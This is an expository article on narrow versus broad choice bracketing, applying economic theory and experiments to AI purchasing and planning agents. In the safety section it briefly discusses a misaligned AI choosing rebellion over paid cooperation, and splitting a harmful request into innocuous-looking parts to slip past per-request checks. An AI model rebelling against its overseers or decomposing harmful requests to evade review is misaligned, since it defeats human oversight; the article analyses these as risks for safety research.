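# Narrow Bracketing of Decisions in AI Agents and Its Effects on Safety and Coherence

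## What it means to bracket a decision narrowly

Choice bracketing is the way an agent groups its choices before comparing options. An agent brackets broadly when it considers all the parts of a decision together and picks the best combination, and narrowly when it settles each part as if the others did not exist. Economists and psychologists have studied narrow bracketing in people for decades. It also matters for AI agents, which now make long series of choices on other people's behalf. Narrow bracketing can waste the owner's money, but it can also limit the harm that an agent with bad aims does.

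Suppose a company has an AI purchasing agent fill two orders, one for monitors and one for chairs, from a single $1,000 budget. Premium monitors cost $650 and are worth 8 points to the company; standard monitors cost $400 and are worth 5. Premium chairs cost $600 and are worth 7 points; standard chairs cost $350 and are worth 5. The agent sees that $650 fits within $1,000 and approves the premium monitors. It then checks $600 against the same $1,000 and approves the premium chairs. Either approval would be sensible by itself, but together they come to $1,250, so the finance department rejects both.

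| Monitors | Chairs | Total cost | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | Premium | $1,250 | 0 (over budget) |
| Premium | Standard | $1,000 | 13 |
| Standard | Premium | $1,000 | 12 |
| Standard | Standard | $750 | 10 |

Real agents do something close to this. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes a browser agent told to choose items for several categories, with the highest total rating it could get for at most $1,000. The agent picked items one by one until it had gone over the budget, then stopped, leaving some categories empty although cheaper items would have fitted. It was not a pure narrow bracketer, because it did check the running total, but it did so too late. Another agent, which could fetch prices and ratings as structured data, wrote a short program that went through the combinations and returned the best one within the budget.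 This is a single task, but it suggests that the width of an agent's bracket depends partly on its tools.

Broader tests show that agents struggle to shop under one budget, but provide less evidence about why. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) has 291 tasks in which an agent must fill a basket using coupons and a spending limit. The best of 22 agent configurations succeeded 61.2% of the time, and constraints that accumulate across items were a main source of failure. An agent can fail this way even when it tries to weigh the whole basket, so these failures don't necessarily indicate narrow bracketing.

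### Three rules for choosing

In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) introduced the term to cover findings from many kinds of decision. They concluded that broad bracketing generally gives people more of what they want, but narrower brackets sometimes produce better decisions. This might happen, for example, when an agent cannot assess the consequences it leaves out.

A decision has parts, or sub-decisions, numbered k = 1, …, K. In part k the agent picks one option x_k from a set X_k. The total outcome is the sum x_1 + … + x_K, and the owner cares only about this total. In the purchasing case, each option is a pair of numbers, points and dollars, which add separately. A utility function u scores outcomes. Here u equals the total points if the total cost is at most $1,000, and zero otherwise.

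The broad rule is to choose all the options together so as to maximise

u(x_1 + … + x_K).

The narrow rule is to take each part k separately and choose x_k so as to maximise

u(x_k).

Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, state both rules in this form. Both use the same u, so a narrow bracketer can have the same preferences as a broad one. The narrow bracketer applies those preferences to each part separately, even though only the total matters. The two rules pick the same options if the utility of a sum always equals the sum of the utilities. The shared budget breaks that equality for the purchasing agent.

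Between the two lies partial-narrow bracketing, which gives weight to the part and to the total. For each part k, the agent chooses x_k so as to maximise

λ·u(x_k) + (1 − λ)·u(x_k + the options chosen in the other parts).

Setting λ = 1 gives the narrow rule. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent has already approved premium monitors. Premium chairs then score 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3, and standard chairs score 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 13 = 5.8, so the agent still buys the premium chairs and overspends. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 3.5 and 9, so it buys the standard chairs.

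With λ = 0 the rule comes close to the broad one, but the agent can get stuck on a combination that is not the best. An agent that has settled on standard monitors and premium chairs gets 12 points and does worse if it changes either order alone. It would have to change both at once to reach 13. Ellis and Freeman deal with this in their experimental analysis by assuming that the agent settles on the best of the combinations that no single change can improve.

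The original papers define the weight differently. Ellis and Freeman put it on the part, as above, while Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, put it on the total. A value of 0.9 therefore means nearly narrow bracketing in Ellis and Freeman but nearly broad bracketing in Rabin and Weizsäcker.

### When the outcomes are uncertain

Much of the theory concerns decisions whose parts are gambles. The usual score for a gamble is its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an agent with no savings whose utility is the square root of its wealth in dollars, a half chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, so the gamble is worth $25 to this agent, although it pays $50 on average.

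An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. This agent would even take a sure $40 over the gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses the same choice as an example, and proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources so that people could pay misaligned ones to cooperate.

If the square-root agent has $1,000 in savings and counts them in the comparison, the gamble is worth about $49.40 to it, so it turns down the sure $40. Its choice depends on bracketing, because it would take the $40 if it left the savings out. Background risk, meaning uncertainty about the total from outside the current choice, can shift a choice in the same way.

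Utility functions with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, avoid this. They have the form 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how strongly the agent dislikes risk. With α = 0.01, the half chance of $100 is worth about $38 whether the agent has nothing, has $1,000, or holds a ticket in an unrelated lottery, so the agent always takes the $40. When gambles are independent of one another, a CARA agent therefore chooses the same options under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Forethought points out that no other kind of risk aversion has this property, and counts it as a practical advantage because a trainer can tell whether the agent chose correctly without knowing what else the agent owns or expects.

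Dominance compares gambles without depending on anyone's attitude to risk. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some. A coin toss for $110 or $10 dominates a coin toss for $100 or $0 by $10, because it is equivalent to the worse gamble plus a sure $10. An agent that prefers more money to less would never pick a dominated gamble from a single menu, but it can pick a dominated combination across two menus. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that any narrow bracketer without constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) preferences will do so in some pair of independent choices.

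### Where an AI agent's decision splits

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter chooses how to divide a decision into parts, whereas an AI agent's decisions are divided by how people build and run the system. These divisions can occur in at least four places.

The most familiar kind of narrow bracketing is between the steps of a task. If an agent arranging a trip books the flight before it considers the hotel, a $180 flight that lands after midnight looks better than a $240 flight at noon, even though the late arrival adds a $120 hotel night. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the standard assumption in work on AI safety is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and such an agent chooses at each point by considering the gambles that its later choices would make available. It would therefore take the extra hotel night into account when choosing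 the flight. An agent that brackets narrowly between steps does not choose this way, so conclusions that rest on the assumption may not apply to it.

Decisions can also be split across episodes, which are separate runs of an agent with a fresh start each time. Suppose an agent restocks a warehouse every Monday and keeps no record of earlier weeks. If each order includes a safety margin of 20 boxes, the warehouse has 200 boxes too many after ten weeks. This agent cannot see its earlier orders, whereas the purchasing agent could have looked at the other parts of its decision but did not. The warehouse fills up either way, but the restocking agent needs a record of its orders, while the purchasing agent needs to use the record it has.

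A third split is between copies of one model. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent assigns work to several teammate agents that research, debug and build in parallel. They coordinate as they work, which widens the bracket. Copies that did not coordinate could each use up most of a shared allowance, as the purchasing agent did with its two orders.

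Copies also raise the question of whose total counts. Forethought contrasts copies that value $5 going to another copy as much as $5 of their own with copies that place no value on the other's $5. By its figures, paying one copy 10 cents a day would be enough to keep all copies of the first sort cooperative, while each copy of the second sort needs its own 10 cents, or $100 a day for a thousand copies. But a copy that cares only about itself has a different goal from the other copies, so strictly speaking it is not bracketing narrowly. The term fits when the copies all pursue the same total and each neglects what the others add to it.

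Finally, a decision can be split between modules, the components of an agent that evaluate options by their own objective or their own information. One module might pick the cheapest supplier, who delivers slowly, and a scheduling module might then pay for an express courier. But a module with limited information doesn't necessarily bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman discuss a model by the economist Lian in which a person makes each decision with different, imperfect information, and chooses the best option given what they expect to choose in the others. This is narrow bracketing only if the person expects, on average, to buy nothing elsewhere. A module that knows little about the rest of the system can still make a guess about it, and even a rough guess would have been enough for the purchasing agent to recognize that not all of the $1,000 was available.

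### Four things it is easily confused with

Short-sightedness means leaving out later consequences. If the monitor and chair orders arrived in the same minute, an agent that ignored later consequences could still get them right by adding the two prices. Conversely, an agent might plan each of two projects ten years ahead and never notice that they need the same machine. Short-sightedness and narrow bracketing overlap when the parts of a decision are successive steps. Myopic training is therefore relevant here, because it gives an action no reward for effects that come through later steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version of such limits might produce agents incapable of long-term planning.

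Correlation neglect is harder to distinguish from narrow bracketing. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) explains that a narrow bracketer can perceive correctly how risks are related but optimises each part in isolation, while an agent that neglects correlation optimises the whole but treats related risks as independent. These errors can lead to different behaviour. For example, the square-root agent, with no savings, holds two contracts on the same coin toss. One pays $100 on heads, the other pays $100 on tails, and a buyer offers $40 for each.

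- A broad bracketer sees that the two contracts together pay a sure $100, and keeps both.
- An agent that neglects the correlation thinks it might win $200 or nothing. It sells one contract and keeps the other.
- A narrow bracketer values each contract at $25, sells both, and ends with $80.

If the contracts paid on two separate coins, the agent that neglects correlation would make no mistake, but the narrow bracketer still could.

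Framing effects are changes in choice caused by wording alone, and they can occur in a single decision. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models a choice between a sure option and a gamble, with 600 people, or units of something else, at risk. In one scenario, the sure option was worded as either "200 people are saved" or "400 people will die". Without further information to read, all six models chose the sure option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and they had to answer directly. They had no other part of the decision to neglect. Presentation can also affect choice by changing the bracket, meaning which decisions are considered together, as when someone lists the four combinations of monitors and chairs in a table.

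The word "narrow" also describes AI systems with a small range of permitted tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses "narrow agentic AIs" that people train for one domain, such as driving a car or running drug-discovery equipment, and may restrict to acting within it. A laboratory robot of that kind may still bracket broadly within its domain by planning all its experiments together around one stock of chemicals. A general assistant with unrestricted access may handle every request as if it were the only one.

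### Safe and hard to exploit

Narrow bracketing leaves an agent open to losses that a broad bracketer would avoid. This makes the agent easier to exploit but not necessarily less safe, because resistance to exploitation and safety are separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other.

Forethought argues that CARA agents are immune to the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it with less than it started with. Such an agent can still be dangerous. Suppose a misaligned CARA agent believes that a rebellion has a 60% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. Its utility can never exceed 1, so cooperation is worth at most 0.51 to it, however large the promised payment. Rebellion for a vast prize is worth nearly 0.6, so it rebels. If it put the chance of success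 at 50% instead, Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 would keep it cooperative. Whether this agent is safe depends on its estimates of those two chances, and its resistance to money pumps is the same in both cases.

A purchasing agent might accept any shipping charge up to $20 per order. A supplier who notices this can split one order into five and collect $100 in shipping. This costs the company only an extra $80, but the same weakness would be more serious if someone wanted something harmful and could break it into five requests that each looked harmless.

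## When separately good choices make a worse whole

Narrow bracketing can produce a combination that nobody would pick on purpose, whatever their attitude to risk. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic example in 1981. Rabin and Weizsäcker later used a version with small stakes, given below with dollars in place of their pounds. A person faces two choices at once and keeps the sum of the results:

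- Choice 1: a sure gain of $2.40 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining $10 and otherwise nothing (B).
- Choice 2: a sure loss of $7.50 (C), or a 75% chance of losing $10 and otherwise nothing (D).

A is tempting because it removes all the risk for only 10 cents less average gain. D is tempting because it offers a chance of losing nothing, and its average loss is the same $7.50 as in C. Of the people Rabin and Weizsäcker paid according to their choices, 28% chose both A and D. The two gambles are independent, so the four combinations have the following outcomes.

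| Combination | Possible totals | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −$5.10 for certain | −$5.10 |
| A and D | 25%: +$2.40; 75%: −$7.60 | −$5.10 |
| B and C | 25%: +$2.50; 75%: −$7.50 | −$5.00 |
| B and D | 6.25%: +$10; 37.5%: $0; 56.25%: −$10 | −$5.00 |

B with C has the same odds as A with D and pays 10 cents more in either case, so it dominates.

Suppose an agent scores a gain by its square root and a loss by minus the square root of its size. Like many people, it then avoids risk when it stands to gain and seeks risk when it stands to lose. When it scores the options separately, A gets 1.55 and B gets 0.79, while C gets −2.74 and D gets −2.37, so it chooses A and D. If it scored the combined outcomes instead, it would choose B with D (−1.58), and it would rank B with C (−1.66) just above A with D (−1.68).

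Unusual tastes are an unlikely explanation for this result. Some theories of choice allow an agent to pick a dominated gamble, for instance because it dreads disappointment. But Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that even under these theories, a broad bracketer would not prefer A with D to B with C, because B with C amounts to A with D plus a sure 10 cents.

### A general recipe for the trap

The agent in this example switches from avoiding risk to seeking it, but a much smaller change in its attitude to risk is enough to make separately good choices combine into a worse whole. This can happen even to an agent that always dislikes risk.

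The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus that amount, which is what the agent would give up to avoid the risk. A coin toss for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, but the earlier agent with no savings and square-root utility values it at $25, so the risk premium is $25. If both outcomes increase by $100, the toss pays $150 on average and the agent values it at about $145.71, so the premium falls to about $4.29.

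Someone can exploit that difference with two offers:

- $26 for certain, or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The agent takes the $26.
- $145 for certain, or a coin toss for $200 or $100. The agent takes the toss.

The agent ends up with $226 or $126. If it had done the opposite each time, it would have had $245 or $145, which is $19 more whichever way the coin fell. It paid a lot to avoid risk in one choice and then accepted the same risk in the other, where avoiding it would have cost very little.

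Rabin and Weizsäcker turned this recipe into a theorem. They assume that:

- the agent faces several choices at once, and only the sum of the results matters;
- the gambles in different choices are independent of one another;
- the agent brackets narrowly, applying one and the same ranking of gambles to each choice separately;
- that ranking covers every pair of gambles, always puts more money above less, and gives each gamble a certainty equivalent.

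Suppose an agent considers each choice separately, and adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes the agent's risk premium for that gamble by more than δ dollars. Then there is a pair of independent choices, each between two options, where the agent picks a combination that is dominated by δ dollars. This means another available combination is at least as good as the chosen one with a guaranteed δ dollars added.

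The theorem also covers agents that do not maximise expected utility, such as those that give small probabilities too much weight. For agents that do, the only safe cases are risk neutrality, where the premium is always zero, and CARA, where it stays constant.

A short calculation shows why there are no others. For a small gamble with variance σ², the risk premium at wealth w is roughly

½ σ² × (−u″(w) / u′(w)).

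This stays the same at every level of wealth only if the ratio −u″/u′ is constant. If the constant is zero, u is a straight line. If it is some other number α, u has the form a − b·e^(−αw), which is the CARA family. For the square-root agent, the ratio is 1/(2w), which falls as the agent gets richer, so $100 made a large difference to its premium.

### How large the loss can be, and how little it takes

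The loss can be far larger than ten cents. Rabin and Weizsäcker measure, in dollars, how far an agent's smooth utility function lies from the nearest CARA function over a range of payoffs. They prove that one pair of choices within that range can cost the agent nearly this amount. For most commonly used utility functions other than CARA, the distance grows without limit as the range widens.

Suppose a loss-averse agent counts each dollar lost as twice as bad as a dollar gained is good. It will pay $24 to avoid a coin toss for plus or minus $100, and in a separate choice it will take a coin toss for $200 or nothing over a sure $99. It finishes with $176 or −$24, but the opposite choices would have given it $199 or −$1, which is $23 more in each case. If all the stakes were 100 times larger, the difference would be $2,300.

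Rabin and Weizsäcker add that narrow bracketing becomes less plausible as the sums grow. This is more reassuring about people, who may stop and think before risking thousands, than about an AI agent that handles each choice in a separate run and cannot see the others, however much money is involved.

Giving some weight to the total doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the square-root agent brackets partially, and picks the combination that maximises

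(1 − λ) × (expected utility of the total) + λ × (sum of the expected utilities of the parts).

Suppose λ is 0.2, so the total gets four times as much weight as the parts. The agent faces two choices together. The first is between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and the second is between $141 for certain and a coin toss for $200 or $100.

| Combination | Possible totals | Score at λ = 0.2 |
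|---|---|---|
| $40 and $141 | $181 for certain | 14.40 |
| $40 and the second toss | $240 or $140 | 14.61 |
| The first toss and $141 | $241 or $141 | 14.33 |
| Both tosses | $300, $200 or $100 | 14.54 |

The agent takes the $40 and the second toss, although the first toss and the $141 would have given it a dollar more in either case. The two combinations score almost the same on the total, but the one with the $40 scores much higher on the parts, because the agent values the first toss at only $25. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that if the utility function is smooth and not CARA, then for any nonzero λ, some pair of choices will lead the agent to make this kind of mistake.

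Rabin and Weizsäcker leave open how often an agent will meet such a pair, but note that an agent facing many varied decisions ends up with a dominated total if just one pair among them has this effect. An agent can also end up worse off without choosing anything dominated, as the square-root agent does when it ignores its $1,000 in savings and takes the sure $40.

### Why CARA escapes

With CARA the expected utility of a total is 1 − E[e^(−α(X+Y))], where E stands for the average over all outcomes. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. When X and Y are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

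E[e^(−α(X+Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αY)].

The agent does best when this product is as small as possible. Both factors are positive, so minimizing each one separately minimizes the product. The option with the smallest E[e^(−αX)] also has the highest expected utility on its own, so an agent that considers each choice alone still arrives at the best combination.

In the paired gambles, an agent with risk aversion α = 0.05 chooses the option with the lower factor in each pair. It takes A (0.887) over B (0.902) and C (1.455) over D (1.487). Together, A and C give a sure loss of $5.10, which no other combination dominates. If α is below about 0.011, the agent dislikes risk so little that it prefers B to A and ends up with B and C.

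No CARA agent takes both A and D. C and D have the same average, so only an agent that likes risk would pick D. An agent with a constant liking for risk would also pick B, because B is riskier than A and better on average.

Few people seem to have this protection. Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that CARA is not the best description of people's attitudes to risk, and that people seem to become less risk-averse as they get richer. They also point out that most estimates of risk attitudes ignore the subjects' income from outside the experiment. These estimates therefore already assume that the subjects bracket narrowly.

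### Where CARA fails too

The factorisation depends on the gambles being independent. Suppose someone offers a CARA agent with α = 0.05 two bets on a single toss of a fair coin. One pays $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and the other pays $12 on tails and loses $10 on heads.

Taken alone, each bet has an expected utility of

1 − (½ × e^(−0.6) + ½ × e^(0.5)) ≈ 1 − 1.099 = −0.099.

Refusing has a utility of zero, so the agent refuses. It would even pay up to $1.88 to avoid either bet. One bet always wins $12 when the other loses $10, so by judging them separately, the agent turns down a sure gain of $2.

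If the bets were on two different coins, the agent would be right to refuse both. The factorisation would then give 1.099 × 1.099 ≈ 1.207, which is worse than the 1 it gets by refusing. On a single coin, the true figure is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. The narrow bracketer makes the same choice in both cases because it can't tell from either bet alone whether the other cancels its risk.

Rabin and Weizsäcker restate a result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in terms of bracketing. Any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral will end up with a dominated total in some series of choices between correlated gambles. A risk-neutral agent avoids this because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the parts are correlated.

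Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles are more surprising than de Finetti's result because they don't rely on correlation. An agent that ignores a bet on the other side of the same coin overlooks something plainly relevant. Ignoring an unrelated gamble looks much more reasonable, but for most utility functions it can still lead to a dominated total.

### Selling dear and buying back cheap

The discussion so far has been about gambles for money. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) asked more generally when an observer can tell a narrow bracketer from a broad one. Their answer applies to goods and work as well as money.

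They define the two kinds of agent by what each one ignores. A broad bracketer chooses the same total whenever the same totals are available, however someone divides them between two menus. A narrow bracketer chooses the same option from one menu whatever is on the other. Let M(X) be the most that an agent would pay for a bundle X when it sees the whole decision at once. Given money as a common measure and some continuity conditions, Fallucchi and Kaufmann proved that no set of choices can separate the two kinds of agent if and only if

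M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y)

for all bundles X and Y.

The proof builds a test for any case where the equation fails. For example, a printer alone might be worth $20 to a company, cartridges alone $10, and the two together $100. If a seller offers the printer at $25 and the cartridges at $15, a narrow bracketer refuses both because each costs more than it is worth alone. A broad bracketer buys both and comes out $60 ahead.

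When the equation fails, the same bundle can be worth more to a narrow bracketer in one choice than in another. That allows arbitrage, meaning a sure gain made by trading with an agent at inconsistent prices. Imagine an agent that runs jobs on a server, where heavy load slows everything down, so that n jobs cost it n²/100 dollars. A trader makes two offers at the same moment:

- The agent can take on 15 jobs for a payment of $2.50. Fifteen jobs cost $2.25, so it accepts.
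- The agent has a contract to run 30 other jobs for the trader, and can pay $6.50 to drop 15 of them. The cost falls from $9 to $2.25, a saving of $6.75, so it accepts.

The agent still has 30 jobs, as it did at the start, but it has paid the trader $4. Being free of 15 jobs was worth $2.25 to the agent in one choice and $6.75 in the other, so the trader could sell it that freedom for more than it paid to buy it back. A broad bracketer would see that accepting both offers would only lose it money. If every job had cost a flat 15 cents, the two values would have been equal and the trader could not have profited.

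Unlike a money pump, this scheme needs no sequence of trades, just two menus and an agent that doesn't add them up.

The equation's requirements depend on what the agent is choosing. For gambles over money, it requires CARA, with Rabin and Weizsäcker's result as a special case. For bundles of several goods, it requires the value of each good to be linear, so that the tenth unit is worth as much as the first. If the goods are risky, the agent must also be risk-neutral. The requirement is weaker when each choice concerns a different good, such as work and money in one menu and food and money in the other. Utility then only has to be linear in money and separable between work and food, meaning that the amount of work doesn't affect the value of food.

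The equation also rules out agents that are swayed by irrelevant options, such as one that switches from a cheap laptop to a mid-priced one when a very expensive one is added to the list. For such an agent, how a decision is divided into menus can change the result, even if its tastes are otherwise simple.

This leaves little room for an agent whose narrow bracketing can be detected but not exploited. Across all possible menus, either narrow bracketing never changes the agent's choices, or some menus make it lose. But a real agent meets only some of those menus, and might never deal with anyone who is looking for the ones that make it lose.

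### Two ways to derive narrow bracketing

The results above assume narrow bracketing and show what losses follow. Zhang and the economist Pauline Vorjohann instead derive narrow bracketing from axioms, which are simple conditions on an agent's preferences. Their models differ on what a narrow bracketer gets wrong.

Zhang begins with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires an agent that prefers gamble P to gamble Q to keep that preference when someone mixes each of them, at the same odds, with a third gamble. Zhang relaxes it. The axiom still applies to the risk from one source as long as the risk from the other source stays fixed, but it need not apply when both vary together. One kind of agent that fits these conditions replaces the risk from each source with its certainty equivalent, and then combines the two sure amounts:

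V = w(CE₁, CE₂).

Suppose the square-root agent faces two independent coin tosses, each for $100 or nothing. Each toss alone is worth $25 to the agent, so Zhang's narrow bracketer values the pair at $50. A broad bracketer considers the possible totals of $200, $100 and nothing, and values the pair at about $73. Zhang also allows for an agent that brackets only one source narrowly, for example by replacing tomorrow's toss with $25 and adding that $25 to each possible outcome of today's toss. That agent would value the pair at about $65.

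Zhang leaves out the partial-narrow rule, which averages a broad score and a narrow score using a weight λ, because narrow bracketing should save effort and averaging the two scores takes more work than computing either one. This is a fair objection to λ as an account of how an agent thinks. It matters less if λ only summarises behaviour, or if a designer has built an agent with both scores in it.

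Vorjohann (2023), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, gives the agent two sets of preferences. The broad ones are what it really wants, and the narrow ones determine what it chooses. One axiom makes the narrow preferences ignore any connection between risks in different brackets. The other makes the two sets agree whenever only one bracket departs from a reference point, which is a familiar outcome such as last year's plan. With two brackets and a reference point (r₁, r₂), the agent then maximises

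E[u(x₁, r₂)] + E[u(r₁, x₂)].

It judges each part using its true utility function, but as though everything else stayed at the reference point.

Suppose a warehouse's output is the number of packers multiplied by the number of packing stations. Last year it had 2 packers and 4 stations. This year an agent has $10,000 to staff and equip it from scratch, and each packer or station costs $1,000. Based on last year's numbers, an extra packer seems to add 4 units of output and an extra station only 2. The agent therefore buys 10 packers and no stations, which produces no output. Five of each would have produced 25 units.

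The example is extreme, but it follows a general pattern in Vorjohann's model. A narrow bracketer moves too far from the reference point when two goods make each other more useful, and stays too close to it when they can replace each other. When two parties bargain, each starting from what it already owns, narrow bracketers trade more than broad ones if the goods make each other more useful, and less if the goods can replace each other. Vorjohann takes this as a reason to doubt the common practice of negotiating each part of a deal separately.

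The models differ on the warehouse example, where nothing is uncertain. Zhang's narrow bracketer would buy five of each, because without risk there is nothing to replace with a certainty equivalent, and w ranks sure outcomes correctly. Vorjohann's narrow bracketer can make mistakes even about outcomes it knows. Fallucchi and Kaufmann's experiment favours Vorjohann here, since their subjects neglected a fixed workload displayed on the same page. Zhang's model could describe such behaviour only as a taste, not a mistake. For gambles over money, though, Zhang's model has the advantage of showing which part of expected utility theory a narrow bracketer gives up.

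### When splitting is harmless

Dividing a decision into parts never makes the result worse if three conditions hold together:

- The outcomes add up. What one part contributes to the total does not depend on what happens in the others.
- The parts share no constraint, so a choice in one part leaves the options in the others unchanged.
- The agent is risk-neutral, or it has CARA preferences and the risks in different parts are independent.

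If an agent fails one of these conditions it may still choose well from the particular menus it meets. It just has no guarantee.

The printer, server and warehouse cases all fail the first condition. The condition always holds when the choices are between guaranteed amounts of money. Attitudes to risk then don't matter, because an agent that takes the most money in each part also ends up with the most money overall.

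The second condition is easy to miss because researchers usually build it into their experiments. Vorjohann (2020), in an earlier version of the same paper, observed that experiments on bracketing avoid a common budget, so that a subject's choice in one part never limits the choices in another. Most real decisions share a budget, and the usual remedy is to divide it in advance. If someone had allotted $650 to monitors and $350 to chairs, the purchasing agent could have settled each order alone and still reached the best total of 13 points. But whoever sets the allotments has to consider both orders, and so makes the broad decision at an earlier stage. Vorjohann notes that budgeting by category works in general only if purchases in one category don't affect the value of purchases in another. In the warehouse, an allotment of $5,000 for packers and $5,000 for stations would have led the agent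 to buy five of each. The agent would not have chosen that split itself, because it always judged an extra packer to be worth twice as much as an extra station.

The third condition doesn't require a CARA agent to consider everything at once. The factorisation works for groups of gambles as well as for single ones, provided the groups are independent of each other. An agent that holds the two coin bets and fifty unrelated investments can judge the bets as a pair and each investment alone, and still choose as well as if it had compared every possible combination.

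## How people and language models bracket in experiments

Experimenters have to infer how people group their choices from what they choose, which is difficult when people's tastes are unknown. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, someone who picks A with D is not bracketing broadly, because B with C offers the same odds and more money. The other answers are much less informative. Someone who picks A with C might be a narrow bracketer who avoids risk in each choice, or a broad bracketer who avoids risk in the total. Each of the four answers fits a narrow bracketer with some attitude to risk, so no answer is evidence against narrow bracketing. A with D doesn't prove narrow bracketing either, since a partial-narrow bracketer or a careless subject could pick the same pair.

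The design therefore gives only a minimum for how many people fail to bracket broadly. Tversky and Kahneman used imaginary stakes 100 times as large as those in the earlier example, and 73% of their subjects chose A with D. When they instead offered a single choice between the two combined gambles, everyone took the better one. Most people evidently didn't add the gambles together themselves, although they recognized the better total when they saw it.

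Rabin and Weizsäcker's paid subjects did better. Of these, 28% chose A with D and 11% chose B with C. The answers of the other 61% or so don't show whether they bracketed narrowly or broadly. To estimate how all their subjects bracketed, Rabin and Weizsäcker assumed that everyone had the same attitude to risk and that each person bracketed either completely narrowly or completely broadly. Under those assumptions, the best fit to the answers from their unpaid survey was 89% narrow bracketers and 11% broad ones. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, because people's attitudes to risk differ a lot.

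### Testing both rules on the same person

Ellis and Freeman designed an experiment whose results could contradict either rule. They ran three versions with students at two Canadian laboratories in 2019 and 2020. In one, 99 students divided tokens between two assets. In another, 102 divided money between two strangers, and in the last, 101 bought imaginary fruit. Everyone completed five rounds on paper, with one or two budgets in each round. Payment depended only on the total from one randomly drawn round.

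To test narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman repeated a budget in different rounds, sometimes alone and sometimes next to another budget, and checked whether people made the same choice from it each time. To test broad bracketing, they offered the same possible totals in two rounds but split them differently, and checked whether people chose the same total in both. Neither test requires the experimenter to know people's preferences.

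In one round of the asset version, a student had 10 tokens to divide between assets A and B, and 16 to divide between assets C and D. A single die roll determined the payoffs. On a low roll (1 to 3), A and C each paid $1 a token. On a high roll (4 to 6), B paid $1.20 a token and D paid $1. A cautious student who split both budgets evenly would get $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. Putting all 10 tokens in B, 14 in C and 2 in D would pay $14 on either roll. Because B pays more per token than D on a high roll, it makes sense to put the small budget in B first and use the large budget to even out the payoffs.

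In another round, students had a single budget of 14 tokens worth $2 each, and most did choose $14 on either roll. A broad bracketer with that preference would have reached the same total from the two smaller budgets. Only about 20% of the students came within one token of consistent choices across the two rounds.

Ellis and Freeman then checked each person's choices across all five rounds, allowing up to two small mistakes. They also identified which of the three rules best described each person's choices.

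| Version | Pass narrow tests | Pass broad tests | Best described as narrow | Best described as broad | Best described as partial-narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets (99 people) | 43% | 0% | 78% | 3% | 6% |
| Strangers (102 people) | 43% | 10% | 75% | 10% | 4% |
| Fruit (101 people) | 40% | 15% | 67% | 28% | 4% |

Across the three versions, narrow bracketing describes 73% of people best, although only 40–43% pass its tests. Passing requires following the rule almost perfectly throughout, which someone choosing at random would almost never do. A rule describes a person best if it fits their answers better than the alternatives do, after a correction for how much each rule permits. The correction matters most for partial-narrow bracketing, which permits so many more answers than narrow bracketing that fitting it is much weaker evidence. Of the roughly 63 million possible sets of answers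 in the asset version, 6 fit narrow bracketing exactly and 35,797 fit partial-narrow bracketing exactly, assuming the person treats both die results alike.

The fruit version removes the problem of unknown tastes altogether, because the experimenters set the payoff:

payment = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)².

Students had a table of payments, so they didn't need to calculate square roots. In one round, they had 30 tokens to spend where both fruits cost 3 tokens each, and 24 tokens to spend where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. A narrow bracketer buys 5 apples and 5 oranges with the first budget and 4 apples and 6 oranges with the second, and earns $15.96. A broad bracketer buys 10 apples with the first and 12 oranges with the second, and earns $17.56.

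Because the formula is known, researchers can directly estimate the weight λ that a student puts on each part. Full narrow bracketing (λ = 1) fitted 64% of the students best, and full broad bracketing (λ = 0) fitted 24%. No student's estimated λ fell between 0.25 and 0.72. Ellis and Freeman conclude that narrow bracketing looks more like a rule of thumb than a mild departure from broad bracketing.

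Some of their narrow bracketers may have used an even simpler rule, spending half the tokens on each fruit. In another fruit round, students had 8 tokens, with apples at 2 tokens and oranges at 1. A narrow bracketer does best with 1 apple and 6 oranges, but 40 of the 101 students bought 2 apples and 4 oranges, which matches an even split of the tokens. The difference counts as two slips, and if only one is allowed, the share that passes all the narrow tests falls from 40% to 16%. Students who halved each budget still ignored the other one, but they didn't choose the best combination within each budget, which the narrow rule requires.

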